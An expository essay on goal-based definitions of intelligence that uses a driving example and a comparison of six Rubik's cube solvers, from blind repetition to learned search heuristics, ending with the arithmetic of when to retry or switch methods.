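# Intelligence as finding strategies that make a goal more likely, and how it differs from blind repetition

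## The definition and its terms

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have no generally accepted definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy. The psychologists among its sources mostly list faculties, such as memory, judgement and the capacity to learn, or write about adapting to one's surroundings. Researchers in artificial intelligence wrote eighteen of the definitions, ten of which mention goals or ends. A fair summary of these goal-based definitions is that a system is intelligent to the degree that it can find strategies that raise its chance of reaching a goal. Such a system is usually contrasted with one that repeats the same moves whether or not they work.

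A goal here is any set of outcomes that count as success, whether or not it is worthy or conscious. The system has to find the strategy itself, which distinguishes intelligence from having good equipment and, on a strict reading, from following instructions that somebody else supplied. The strategy also has to make success more likely, but it doesn't have to succeed. A man who bets his savings on one number at roulette and wins has reached his goal without a good strategy. A doctor whose treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from one in ten to four in ten has found a good one, even if the patient dies.

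It may be a mistake to ask whether such a definition is correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a replacement for a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory. Carnap's four criteria were similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness (whether the concept helps people state general laws) and simplicity. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but fails because it is nothing like what people mean by the word. The goal-based definition is simple, and it becomes exact once somebody fixes the goal and the comparison behind the word "raise". It is weaker on similarity, because its wording includes chess programs and, read loosely, thermostats.

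### A drive to the hardware store

Two newcomers to a town illustrate the basic terms. The example comes from *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Alice memorises her route to the hardware store: left on Third Street, left at the second stoplight, two more blocks, right into the parking lot. Beth learns a map of the town. Suppose that roadworks, which are not part of the original example, close Third Street one morning.

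Each woman is an *agent*, which is anything that takes actions and that an observer can describe as having a goal. The *goal* here is the set of outcomes in which she is inside the store before it closes. Arriving by the back entrance or with a scratched bumper counts, unless she adds a condition. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the car is, which way it faces, which streets are open, and what time it is. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on the present state and what has happened so far. The history matters because the driver may need to turn differently when she reaches the same corner again, once she knows that the street beyond it is a dead end.

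At the barrier, Beth thinks of possible routes and checks whether each one ends at the store. This is *search*, which means generating possible moves or plans and testing them against the goal. She starts with streets that head roughly towards the store rather than checking every route in town. A rule of thumb like this, for choosing which options to try first, is a *heuristic*. It can mislead her, for instance if a river with only one bridge lies in the way.

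Other drivers might do other things at the same barrier.

| Term | Meaning | At the barrier on Third Street |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | A list of moves that the agent makes in order without looking at the state | The driver makes the turns on her list and runs into the barrier |
| Fixed method | Rules that choose moves by looking at the state but never change after failure | She always takes the next right at a barrier, and keeps to the rule after it has led her back to the same barrier |
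| Blind repetition | Making the same attempt again although the evidence gives no reason to expect a different result | She circles the block and tries Third Street again, past a sign saying that it reopens next month |
| Random search | Trying moves or candidate solutions by chance, without using earlier results | She tosses a coin at every corner |
| Trial and adjustment | Trying something, observing the result and changing the next attempt because of it | She tries Fourth Street, sees that it is one-way against her, and goes on to Fifth |

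Following a fixed sequence is not a flaw in itself. On an ordinary day, Alice may well reach the store sooner than Beth, who spends time planning. Alice's list becomes blind repetition only when she follows it again despite the sign.

Other strategies can be measured against coin-tossing. In *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), an episode of Sam Harris's Waking Up podcast, the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer explained the mathematical idea of information with a drive across a city. Driving at random takes much longer than following directions, and the difference in time measures the value of the directions. *Search efficiency* uses a similar comparison. Divide the time or other resources a random walk needs to reach the goal by what the agent needs, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is the agent's search efficiency. If aimless driving took 5,000 minutes on average and Beth took five,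 the ratio would be 1,000 and her search efficiency 3. An agent that took as long as aimless driving would score 0, and a slower one would score below 0.

### Where the parts come from

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed that people recognise a mind at work by its pursuit of a fixed goal through varied means. He compared iron filings attracted to a magnet with Romeo, who is attracted to Juliet. If a card is placed between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or goes round. The filings follow one path, whether or not it happens to reach the magnet, while Romeo changes his path to reach Juliet. This criterion already distinguishes intelligence from blind repetition, but it doesn't measure how intelligent something is, since Romeo meets it whether he finds a ladder within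 a minute or needs a year.

The idea of increasing the chance of success comes from the engineer James Albus, who in 1991 defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. As Legg and Hutter quote him, appropriate action is "that which increases the probability of success". Of the eighteen AI definitions they collect, only Ricardo Gudwin's also mentions probability. Under Albus's definition, an agent can act intelligently and still fail. Intermediate steps count too, because he defined success as achieving subgoals that support the ultimate goal. He did not specify where the appropriate action comes from. A reflex that pulls a hand off a stove increases the probability of avoiding a burn without any search for a strategy.

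Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, AI researchers writing in the same year, centred their definition on search. They defined intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that looks immense beforehand. The solution must be found quickly but only has to be adequate, not the best, so Beth need not find the shortest detour. They also specified that the space appears immense to observers, so the judgement depends on the observer. Somebody who already knows the trick would not see the space as large. Their definition leaves out uncertainty and does not cover an agent that improves its odds without ever reaching a solution.

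John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes a faster car, money and a friend in the roads department, even though each raises Alice's chance of getting to the store before closing time. His wording gives no standard of comparison and does not explain what a goal is. In *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, Matuschak records the resulting question of whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answered that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. The definition of an agent given above, as something that an observer can describe as having a goal, takes the same approach.

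In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is acting to bring about a particular outcome. They count anything that does this work as an intelligence, whatever its insides, and compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but they are all engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion.

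Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two because prediction has an objective score. Suppose that the sky is blue on eight days out of ten, and that a forecaster scores the probability she gave to the actual colour. If she always announces 100 percent blue, she scores 0.8 on average. If she announces 80 percent blue and 20 percent grey, she scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (the supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second product). This rule therefore rewards her for overstating her confidence. If she scores the logarithm of the probability instead, her average score for announcing a probability *q* of blue is 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.8, the honest figure. Logarithmic scores also add up, so she gets the same total for predicting the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground whether she treats them as one question or two. They infer that minds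 with the same information will tend to converge on the same predictions as they get better at predicting.

Steering has no such convergence, because the destination can be anything. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem here. As they summarise it, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. The probabilities can be judged for accuracy, while the ranking can be anything. They grant that prediction and steering are harder to separate in a working mind than in theory, since good prediction takes experiments and planning those takes steering.

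This account makes explicit what the older definitions assumed, that Beth cannot choose a street without anticipating where it leads. It also explains why nobody can judge how well an agent steers before knowing where the agent was trying to go. It does not explain how the skill arose, and one of its examples, the stock market, does not fit the one-sentence definition well, because the market predicts company prices very well but has no obvious destination. Chen sees a similar gap in definitions based on prediction alone and adds a second ability, benefiting from the predictions.

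### Who brought in the Rubik's cube

The use of the cube to illustrate this kind of definition comes from Krakauer. In *Ingenious* (2015), an interview with the magazine Nautilus, he described three ways of handling a scrambled cube. Turning it at random is ignorance, and solving it that way would take many lifetimes. Rotating a single face forever is stupidity, which is worse than ignorance because it never solves the cube, even in infinite time. He uses "stupidity" in a technical sense, to mean a rule under which more data does not improve the chance of being right. Intelligence is a set of rules that guarantees a solution within some number of steps.

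A looser version appears in The Forking Paths' *The Evolution of Stupidity (and Octopus Intelligence)*, which discusses Krakauer's cube and describes intelligence as solving a problem significantly faster than random trial would. The two versions differ on rules that usually solve the cube quickly but sometimes get stuck. Such rules easily beat chance but don't guarantee a solution, so they meet only the looser standard. The one-sentence definition agrees with the looser version, since it requires only that a strategy make the goal more likely. Krakauer was still working with the cube a decade later, in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* (2025).

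In a book published as early as 1983, the astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance formation of a single protein to a blindfolded person solving a Rubik's Cube by random turns, as Korthof (1999) recounts in *Fred Hoyle's The Intelligent Universe*. Hoyle was making an argument about the origin of life, which Korthof rejects, and did not define intelligence.

### Three ambiguities

The word "raised" requires a comparison, and Albus did not give one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky compares an agent's outcome with a random pick from all possible outcomes. He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divides by the total, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. In a town of 1,024 addresses with one hardware store, reaching the store scores 10 bits, wherever the drive began. Krakauer compares the agent with random movement, so the starting point matters: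 someone who starts at the corner opposite the store will soon reach it even by choosing turns at random. A third option is to compare the agent with its own past. Roger Schank's entry in the Legg and Hutter collection reads "Intelligence means getting better over time". By that definition, an expert with nothing left to improve would show no intelligence.

People also disagree about whether "find" means that an agent must discover its strategy or may simply have one. In *Say Not "Complexity"*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls asking a prospective student how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's cube. He dismissed the preprogrammed way as trivial and wanted to know how the AI would work out the laws of the cube for itself and invent the idea of a "macro", a short series of turns that it could reuse as a unit. By that standard, a program with a stored method hasn't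 found a strategy, because its programmer found it. Krakauer's 2015 wording is looser and doesn't depend on where the rules came from.

At a later workshop, Krakauer took a position between these two. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), he held that intelligence is the *acquisition* of rules and representations that help to solve problems, and that people can legitimately acquire them from their community, so a child who learns the cube from a friend qualifies. Dennett had spoken of less intelligent systems as having "competence without comprehension". Krakauer replied that experts also have a kind of incomprehension, which they have learned. A tennis champion, for example, can think about the plan of the match because she no longer thinks about her strokes. If he is right, an observer who watches only the performance may be unable to tell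 whether an agent ever had to find its strategy. François Chollet, another AI researcher, avoids this difficulty by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

The phrase "a goal" could mean one goal or many. If any single goal is enough, then Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was highly intelligent, because it made winning at chess much more likely. But it could not play checkers, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that no chess program could find its way to city hall. Legg and Hutter exclude the single-goal reading by requiring success across a wide range of environments. Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, also produced excellent chess and good play on Atari video games, though they could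 not have fetched milk from a shop. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that nobody has a formal way to count environments and challenges, so "more general" remains an informal judgement.

Counting goals reached would not reliably distinguish intelligence from repetition either. If Alice and Beth drive only to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office for a month, they reach the same number of goals, and Alice may get there faster. The difference between them shows when they first have to drive somewhere new, such as the dentist.

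## Six ways to turn a Rubik's cube

One of Krakauer's three solvers turns a single face, another turns at random, and the third follows rules that guarantee a solution. Simple arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Rules that guarantee a solution also differ enormously, from a list of turns too long for anyone to finish to a search that finds the shortest route, so this section compares six solvers.

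### Moves and positions

A standard cube has 26 visible pieces. The six face centres spin in place, so they determine the colour each face must become. The eight corner pieces, with three stickers each, and the twelve edge pieces, with two each, move around. A move here is a quarter turn of one face in either direction, so the solver always has 12 possible moves. Cube notation uses a letter for each face (U for up, D for down, and L, R, F and B for left, right, front and back) and an apostrophe for an anticlockwise turn, so R U' means the right face clockwise and then the top face anticlockwise. Many writers count a half turn as one move, but below it counts as two unless the text says otherwise.

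Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, counts the cube's positions from the arrangements of its pieces. The eight corners can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, and each can sit in its place in three ways, for a factor of 3⁸ = 6,561. The twelve edges can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and each can sit in two ways, for a factor of 2¹² = 4,096. The product is about 5.2 × 10²⁰, but turning the faces reaches only a twelfth of these arrangements, so a cube taken apart and reassembled at random has a one in twelve chance of being solvable by turning. The twists of seven corners determine the twist of the eighth (a factor of 3), the flips of eleven edges determine the flip of the twelfth (a factor of 2), and the order of the corners is an even rearrangement exactly when the order of the edges is (another factor of 2). That leaves 43,252,003,274,489,856,000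 positions, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

A quarter turn moves each of four corners one place round, which always changes an even rearrangement of the corners into an odd one, or the reverse. The positions therefore fall into two equal halves, and every quarter turn moves the cube from one half to the other. So any two solutions of the same scramble differ in length by an even number of quarter turns.

### Repeating one sequence

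Repeatedly turning one face of a scrambled cube produces only four positions, because the fourth quarter turn brings back the original scramble. Repeating any sequence of moves also eventually brings back the starting position. *how to solve a rubiks cube in one easy step* (The Aperiodical, 2014) describes how its writer sat with the solved office cube, idly repeating a quarter turn of one face followed by a quarter turn of the whole cube. The writer knew that the cube had to return to its solved state eventually, and was puzzled that it was taking so long.

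Repeating a sequence must eventually return the cube to its starting position. The number of positions is finite, so some position must eventually appear again. Because every sequence is reversible, the first position to reappear is always the starting one. For example, if the cube looks the same after 50 repeats as after 20, undoing 20 repeats in both cases shows that it also looked the same after 30 repeats as at the start. Once the starting position returns, further repeats can't produce any new positions.

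The length of the cycle depends on the sequence, not on the scramble. The longest possible cycle takes 1,260 repeats. One sequence with this cycle length moves three corners in a ring, the other five corners in a second ring, and seven edges in a third. It also swaps the edges in each of two pairs and leaves one edge in place. A corner in the ring of three returns to its place after three repeats, but if it comes back twisted by a third of a turn, it needs nine repeats to return the right way up. The ring of five, twisted in the same way, needs 15. The ring of seven edges needs seven, and the pairs need four if the edges come back flipped. The whole cube returns to its start after 1,260 repeats because that is the smallest number that 9, 15, 7 and 4 all divide.

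If the cube is checked only after each full repeat, then repeating one sequence can solve at most 1,260 different scrambles. The chance of solving a random scramble this way is at most 1,260 divided by 4.3 × 10¹⁹, the number of possible positions, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Turning only one face lowers the chance to 4 divided by the same number, or about 9 × 10⁻²⁰, including the chance that the cube was already solved. Continuing past 1,260 repeats does not help, since repeat 1,261 gives the same position as repeat 1.

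The cube could also reach the solved position partway through a repeat. Repeating a sequence of ten turns visits at most 12,600 positions before it cycles, which raises the limit on the chance of solving the cube to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A one percent chance would require a sequence at least 340 trillion turns long.

### Turning at random

The solver could also choose each turn by rolling a twelve-sided die. Every position has 12 turns leading into it and 12 leading out, so in the long run random turning visits all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions equally often. Starting from a solved cube, it therefore takes 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns on average to return to solved. The first turn always leaves the cube one turn from solved. The 12 cubes it can produce are rotations or mirror images of one another, so the average wait from each is the same, one turn less than 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

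A cube one turn from solved has a 1 in 12 chance of being solved on the next turn, but its average wait is long because in the other 11 cases the solver usually wanders off among the rest of the positions. The time spent there makes up almost the whole average. Any other scramble has to pass through one of the 12 positions one turn from solved, so its average wait is even longer.

Making 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns would take about 1.37 trillion years at one turn a second, roughly a hundred times the age of the universe, and about 1.37 million years at a million turns a second. Krakauer's "many lifetimes" is therefore an understatement. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise treat random exploration as hopeless on deep scrambles. In their test, *CubeBench*, language models working without solver tools failed every scramble eight or more turns deep.

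Random turning is still better than repetition. From a random scramble, the chance of meeting the solved cube within a given number of turns is at most that number plus one, divided by 4.3 × 10¹⁹. Eighty years at one turn a second come to about 2.5 billion turns, which gives a chance of at most one in 17 billion. That limit is about two million times higher than the limit for the positions reached at the end of each repetition of a fixed sequence. The chance also keeps growing, and approaches certainty if the solver never stops, whereas repeating a sequence adds no further chance once the cube has returned to its starting position.

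### A fixed sequence through every position

A solver could avoid the wasted moves of random turning by never visiting a position twice. Jaap's Puzzle Page describes a sequence of moves, which some people call the Devil's Algorithm, that takes a puzzle through every position exactly once. In 1996, when nobody knew whether such a sequence existed for the cube, enthusiasts were discussing it by e-mail as the "simplest" solution.

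Bruce Norskog later found a Hamiltonian circuit for the cube, which is a closed route that visits every position once. cuBer Bruce's *A Hamiltonian circuit for Rubik's Cube* explains how he did it. Norskog began with the two turns U R, which bring the cube back to its start after 105 repeats and pass through 210 positions. Turns of the top and right faces alone can produce 73,483,200 positions, which split into 349,920 separate loops of 210. Certain pairs of loops are easy to connect, so he used a search to link all of them into one.

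He then allowed turns of the bottom face, which gave him 2,177,280 copies of the big loop to connect. Adding the left face multiplied the result by 132, and adding the front face multiplied it by 2,048. The product of 73,483,200, 2,177,280, 132 and 2,048 is exactly the number of positions of the cube, so the back face never has to turn. His specification fits in a compressed file of about seven megabytes, while the sequence itself would fill some 43 billion gigabytes at one byte per turn.

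Following Norskog's sequence from a random scramble solves the cube after about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ turns on average. At a million turns a second, that takes about 685,000 years, which is at most half the average for random turning. Success is guaranteed within 1.37 million years, and the solver never has to examine the scramble. As with repetition and random turning, someone must still notice when the cube is solved and stop turning.

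No shorter list can solve every scramble. After each turn of a fixed list, the cube is solved for exactly one starting position, the one that the turns so far undo. Each turn adds at most one scramble to those the list can solve, so a list that solves them all needs at least one turn for every position except the solved one. Norskog's sequence has exactly that many turns.

Anyone who ignores the cube's state, whether they repeat turns, roll dice or read from a list, has at most a 101 in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ chance of solving a random scramble within 100 turns. *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* mentions competitors who solve cubes blindfolded, but this limit does not apply to them because they study the scramble before they cover their eyes.

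### Layer by layer

A beginner who looks at the cube can solve it in a few minutes. The usual method solves the cube layer by layer. It has many variants, and a common one goes as follows.

The solver picks a colour, say white, and places the four white edges around the white centre, so that they form a cross and their other stickers match the side faces. Most people can work this out alone, because there are few solved pieces to disturb yet. The solver then places the four white corners, turning the top layer until each corner is above its slot. Inserting it takes three turns, or eight if the white sticker faces up. The first layer is complete after about 30 to 35 turns.

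The solver next places the four middle-layer edges, each with a memorised sequence of eight turns, such as U R U' R' U' F' U F, or its mirror image. Including a turn or so to line up each edge, this takes about 35 turns.

Four jobs remain in the last layer:

1. Flip its edges until they show a cross of the last colour. The sequence F R U R' U' F' does this in one to three applications, or the cross may already be there.
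2. Move these edges to their proper places, using a sequence of eight quarter turns once or twice.
3. Move the corners to their proper places, using another eight-turn sequence once or twice.
4. Twist the corners the right way up.

In the last step, many beginners fix the twisted corners by repeating R' D' R D. They hold a twisted corner at the top right of the front face, repeat the four turns two or four times until it sits correctly, then turn the top layer to bring up the next twisted corner. The finished layers look scrambled along the way, but they return when the last corner is right, because the total number of repeats is then a multiple of six, and six repeats leave the cube unchanged. The method ends by repeating the same moves, and it works because the solver watches the corner and knows when to stop.

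The last layer takes perhaps 40 to 70 turns, for a total of a hundred or somewhat more. Published figures agree with this rough total. Korf says such strategies take 50 to 100 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and reports that his 1985 program, which learned to solve the cube, needed 86 on average. Rokicki and Davidson (2014), in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*, estimate that the solutions in early booklets took around 140 quarter turns in the worst case.

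The method needs so many turns because every quarter turn moves eight of the twenty movable pieces. Late in the solution, almost any turn disturbs solved pieces, so a sequence that places one more piece has to move them out of the way and then back. At around five turns a piece, twenty pieces take about a hundred turns. In return, the solver has little to remember. According to a TU Berlin page, the simpler methods require only a few memorised sequences, mostly of up to about ten moves, but almost never find the shortest route.

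This is a fixed method, as defined earlier. Whether following it counts as intelligence depends on how much weight one gives to who found the rules. Looking at the cube's state reduces the number of turns from about 10¹⁹ to about 10².

### Searching with an estimate of the distance

Korf wanted to find the shortest solution to a random scramble, which, as far as he could tell, nobody had done before. He counted a half turn as one move, so his program had 18 possible moves. Removing obvious duplicates, such as turning the same face twice in a row, leaves about 13.3 choices at each step. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by about that much, reaching about 2.5 × 10²⁰ at 18 moves. No computer of the time could try them all, so Korf needed a way to discard most of them early.

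His program did this with a lower bound on the distance to the solved cube. Suppose it is looking for solutions of at most 18 moves and has tried ten. If the position it has reached needs at least nine more, the total would exceed 18, so the program abandons that line. The procedure, called IDA* (iterative-deepening A*), searches every line up to some limit, and if it finds no solution, it raises the limit and starts again. The failed rounds together add only 8 percent to the work, because each round is about 13 times as large as the one before.

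The lower limit came from tables that Korf called *pattern databases*, following Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer, who had used them on a sliding-tile puzzle. If all the edge stickers were painted grey, only the eight corners would matter, and these have just 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 arrangements. Korf's program worked outwards from the solved cube, one move at a time, and recorded the fewest moves that would solve each arrangement, which is never more than 11. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so the table's entry can be too low for the whole cube but never too high.

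He made two more tables, each covering six of the twelve edges and containing 42,577,920 entries. For every position in the search, the program looked up all three numbers and kept the largest. It could not add them, because one turn moves both corners and edges, so the sum might count the same turn twice. The tables took an hour to build and 82 megabytes to store.

Because the estimate is never too high (researchers call such an estimate *admissible*), the program never abandons a line that could lead to a solution within the current limit. The limit rises one move at a time, so the first solution the program finds is a shortest one.

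Korf scrambled ten cubes with 100 random moves each. One needed 16 moves to solve, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The easiest search generated 3.7 billion positions and the hardest about a trillion. At 700,000 positions a second, that is about an hour and a half for the easiest and 17 days for the hardest. The searches were feasible because the program had a good estimate of how many moves remained. A simpler estimate, which adds up how far each edge piece is from home and divides by four, averages 5.5 moves, and an 18-move search using it would have taken over 250 years. The estimate from the three tables averages 8.9 moves, and a full search to 18 moves using it should take less than four weeks.

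Korf also proposed that the number of positions a search generates should be roughly the number of positions of the puzzle divided by the number of entries in the tables, so doubling the memory halves the search. For his cubes, this rule predicts 250 billion positions, and the actual average was 353 billion. IDA* with pattern databases is still in use. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) uses it to compute the exact distances for its test of AI models.

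The hardest positions of a Rubik's cube need 26 quarter turns to solve, or 20 moves if a half turn counts as one move. By 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite had proved that 52 such moves are always enough, or at most 104 quarter turns. Michael Reid lowered the limit to 42 quarter turns in 1995, and three years later he proved that one position needs 26. In 2014 Rokicki and Davidson used about 29 years of processor time at the Ohio Supercomputer Center to show that 26 are always enough.

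Very few scrambles are that hard. Rokicki and Davidson know of only three positions that need 26 quarter turns, and they are rotations of one another. By their counts, about three quarters of all positions are 20 or 21 quarter turns from solved, and the average is 20.7. A perfect solver therefore needs about a fifth as many turns as a beginner.

### Learning the estimate

Korf's tables depend on somebody seeing that corners and edges make useful sub-puzzles, and they don't carry over to much larger puzzles, such as the 4×4×4 cube. DeepCubeA, which Forest Agostinelli and colleagues published in 2019, replaced the tables with a neural network trained to estimate the distance from any position to the solved cube. If the best position one turn away seems to be seven turns from solved, training moves the network's estimate for the current position towards eight. The solved cube counts as zero,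 so the estimates gradually become accurate near it first and then further away.

DeepCubeA used the estimates in a version of A*, a search that always continues from the position with the lowest total of turns already made plus estimated turns remaining. On 1,000 scrambles, its solutions averaged 21.50 quarter turns, compared with 20.64 for the shortest possible solutions, and 60.3 percent were as short as possible.

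The rest were too long partly because a network, unlike a pattern database, can overestimate the distance to the goal. If it does so for a position on the shortest route, the search may finish by a longer route first. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) trains networks with a penalty up to a hundred times heavier for estimates that are too high, and then subtracts a safety margin. On the 2×2×2 cube, this cut the number of positions searched by up to 83 percent, and no overestimates appeared in testing.

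However, the margin is less safe than Sahay argues. He sets it by comparing the network's estimates with the number of turns in each scramble, but those turns can cancel out. A ten-turn scramble may be only six turns from solved, and an estimate of eight would pass the check even though it is two turns too high.

*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of training that needs less computation. A solved cube is scrambled at random, and a network learns to predict from the position alone how many turns the scramble had. This number is usually larger than the true distance to the solved cube, but it is good enough to tell which of two positions is nearer. The solver uses beam search, which looks at all neighbours of the positions it holds and keeps a fixed number of the most promising ones (the beam width). It ran with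 26 separately trained networks and a beam width of about 17 million, and took the shortest solution for each scramble. These solutions averaged 20.669 quarter turns on DeepCubeA's 1,000 scrambles.

Chervov and colleagues give the share of shortest possible solutions as 98.4 percent in one place and 97.6 percent in another. The first figure must be right. They list 16 scrambles that they never solved in the fewest turns, and a solution that misses the minimum is at least two quarter turns too long. Sixteen solutions with two extra turns each add 0.032 to the average over 1,000 scrambles, which is the gap between their average of 20.669 turns and the optimal average of 20.637. For the 4×4×4 cube nobody knows the optimum, but their solutions averaged 46.5 turns, against 53.5 for the best entries in a 2023 contest with over a thousand teams.

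*Node Classification and Search on the Rubik's Cube Graph with GNNs* (2025) also combines a learned distance with A*, but its network sorts positions into distance classes. Other recent work aims to reduce the search itself. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) train a network to turn each position into a list of numbers, so that positions a few turns apart get similar lists. The network could use a shortcut, matching positions by the stickers that haven't moved during a scramble, so they also train it to tell apart early and late positions from the same scramble. The resulting solver can solve any cube without a separate search algorithm, but its solutions are longer.

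Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, train a network to estimate the probability that each of the 12 turns is the right one, rather than the distance to the solved cube. Always making the most probable turn solves 47 percent of scrambles within 100 turns. A beam of 8 solves 98 percent, and a beam of 64 solves all of them, in 25.3 turns on average. A single network of the kind that Chervov and colleagues use solves none with a beam of 1 and 69 percent with a beam of 64. With a beam of 262,144 the two networks are almost equal, at 21.20 and 21.15 turns. This resembles Korf's trade between memory and search, since a better-trained network needs less search for the same result, and a wide search makes up for much of a weaker network's disadvantage.

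The table compares the six solvers on a random scramble. A solver "looks at the state" if the cube's state affects which turns it chooses. Checking the cube only to know when to stop doesn't count. A solver "uses results" if what happened in earlier tries, on a real cube or in a computer simulation, changes what it tries next.

| Solver | Looks at the state | Uses results | Reaches the goal | Quarter turns needed |
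|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one sequence | No | No | Almost never; the chance is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the ends of repeats | No number is enough for most scrambles |
| Random turning | No | No | Yes, if it never stops | More than 4.3 × 10¹⁹ on average |
| Fixed sequence through every position | No | No | Always | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ on average, 4.3 × 10¹⁹ at most |
| Layer by layer | Yes | No, the rules stay the same | Always | A hundred or somewhat more |
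| Search with pattern databases | Yes | Yes, a failed round raises the limit | Always, by a shortest route | About 21 on average and 26 at most, if set to minimise quarter turns |
| Search with a learned estimate | Yes | Yes, in training and during the search | On every test scramble if the search is wide enough, but without a guarantee | About 21 on average with a wide search |

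## When repeating an attempt is blind and when it is sensible

On a Rubik's Cube, repeating one sequence becomes useless once the starting position returns, because each turn always has the same effect. In most of life, an action that fails once can work later, so repeating it isn't necessarily blind. Somebody who rings a friend and gets no answer may get one an hour later, and a basketball player who misses a free throw should usually take the next one in much the same way.

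### What makes repetition blind

An agent repeats an attempt blindly when the attempt has already failed, the circumstances are the same, and the agent has no evidence that the repeat could end differently. The circumstances include everything that affects the result. A beginner who repeats the moves R' D' R D on the last layer of a Rubik's Cube is not repeating an attempt in this sense, because each repeat starts from a new position.

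Whether a repeat is blind depends on the evidence available beforehand, not on how the repeat turns out. A driver who goes back to Third Street despite the sign has repeated blindly, even if the crew happens to have finished early. If a gambler is trying to roll a six with a die that, unknown to her, never shows one, her first repeats are hopeless but not blind. After 20 rolls without a six, she has some reason to suspect the die, because a fair one would do this only 2.6 percent of the time. After 100 rolls, when the chance is about one in 80 million, further repeats are blind. The evidence includes what the agent could have noticed, because otherwise an agent that never looked at its results could never repeat blindly.

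A repeated attempt can end differently if the result depends on chance, if circumstances change between tries, as when a friend who was out comes home, or if the agent changes, as it does with practice. An agent may also not yet know whether its method works, and a single failure may be only weak evidence against it. Continuing is then persistence rather than blind repetition, though it can still be a mistake if a better method is available.

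### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a key from a drawer has a 5 percent chance of fitting a lock. If it fails once, it will fail every time, so trying it twenty times gives the same 5 percent chance of opening the lock as trying it once.

Suppose each try succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 59 tries. If *p* is known to be 0.05, the twenty-first try still has a 5 percent chance of success after twenty failures.

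The key and the independent tries have the same success rate on the first attempt, so nobody can tell from that rate alone whether repetition will help. Anyone who draws many answers from a language model in the hope that one is right faces the same uncertainty.

With practice, the chance of success on each try rises. If it starts at 5 percent and increases by one percentage point after each try, the twentieth try has a 24 percent chance, and the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is about 96 percent.

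### How many failures before switching

Usually the agent doesn't know *p*. Suppose a method is equally likely to be sound, succeeding on 30 percent of tries, or useless, never succeeding. A rival method is known to succeed on 10 percent of tries. The uncertain method is better for the first try, because its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent.

A sound method fails *k* times in a row with chance 0.7ᵏ, and a useless one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is sound after *k* failures is

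0.5 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.5 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.5 × 1) = 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 1).

After one failure this is 41.2 percent, so the next try has a 0.412 × 0.3 = 12.4 percent chance of success. After two failures it is 32.9 percent, and the next try has a 9.9 percent chance. Trying the rival is now slightly more likely to succeed.

Someone who needs a single success should switch at this point. Trying the method twice and then switching to the rival takes 9.3 tries on average, compared with 10 for the rival alone. Waiting for a third failure raises the average only to 9.31, but waiting for ten raises it to 11.8. Someone who never switches has a 50% chance of never succeeding.

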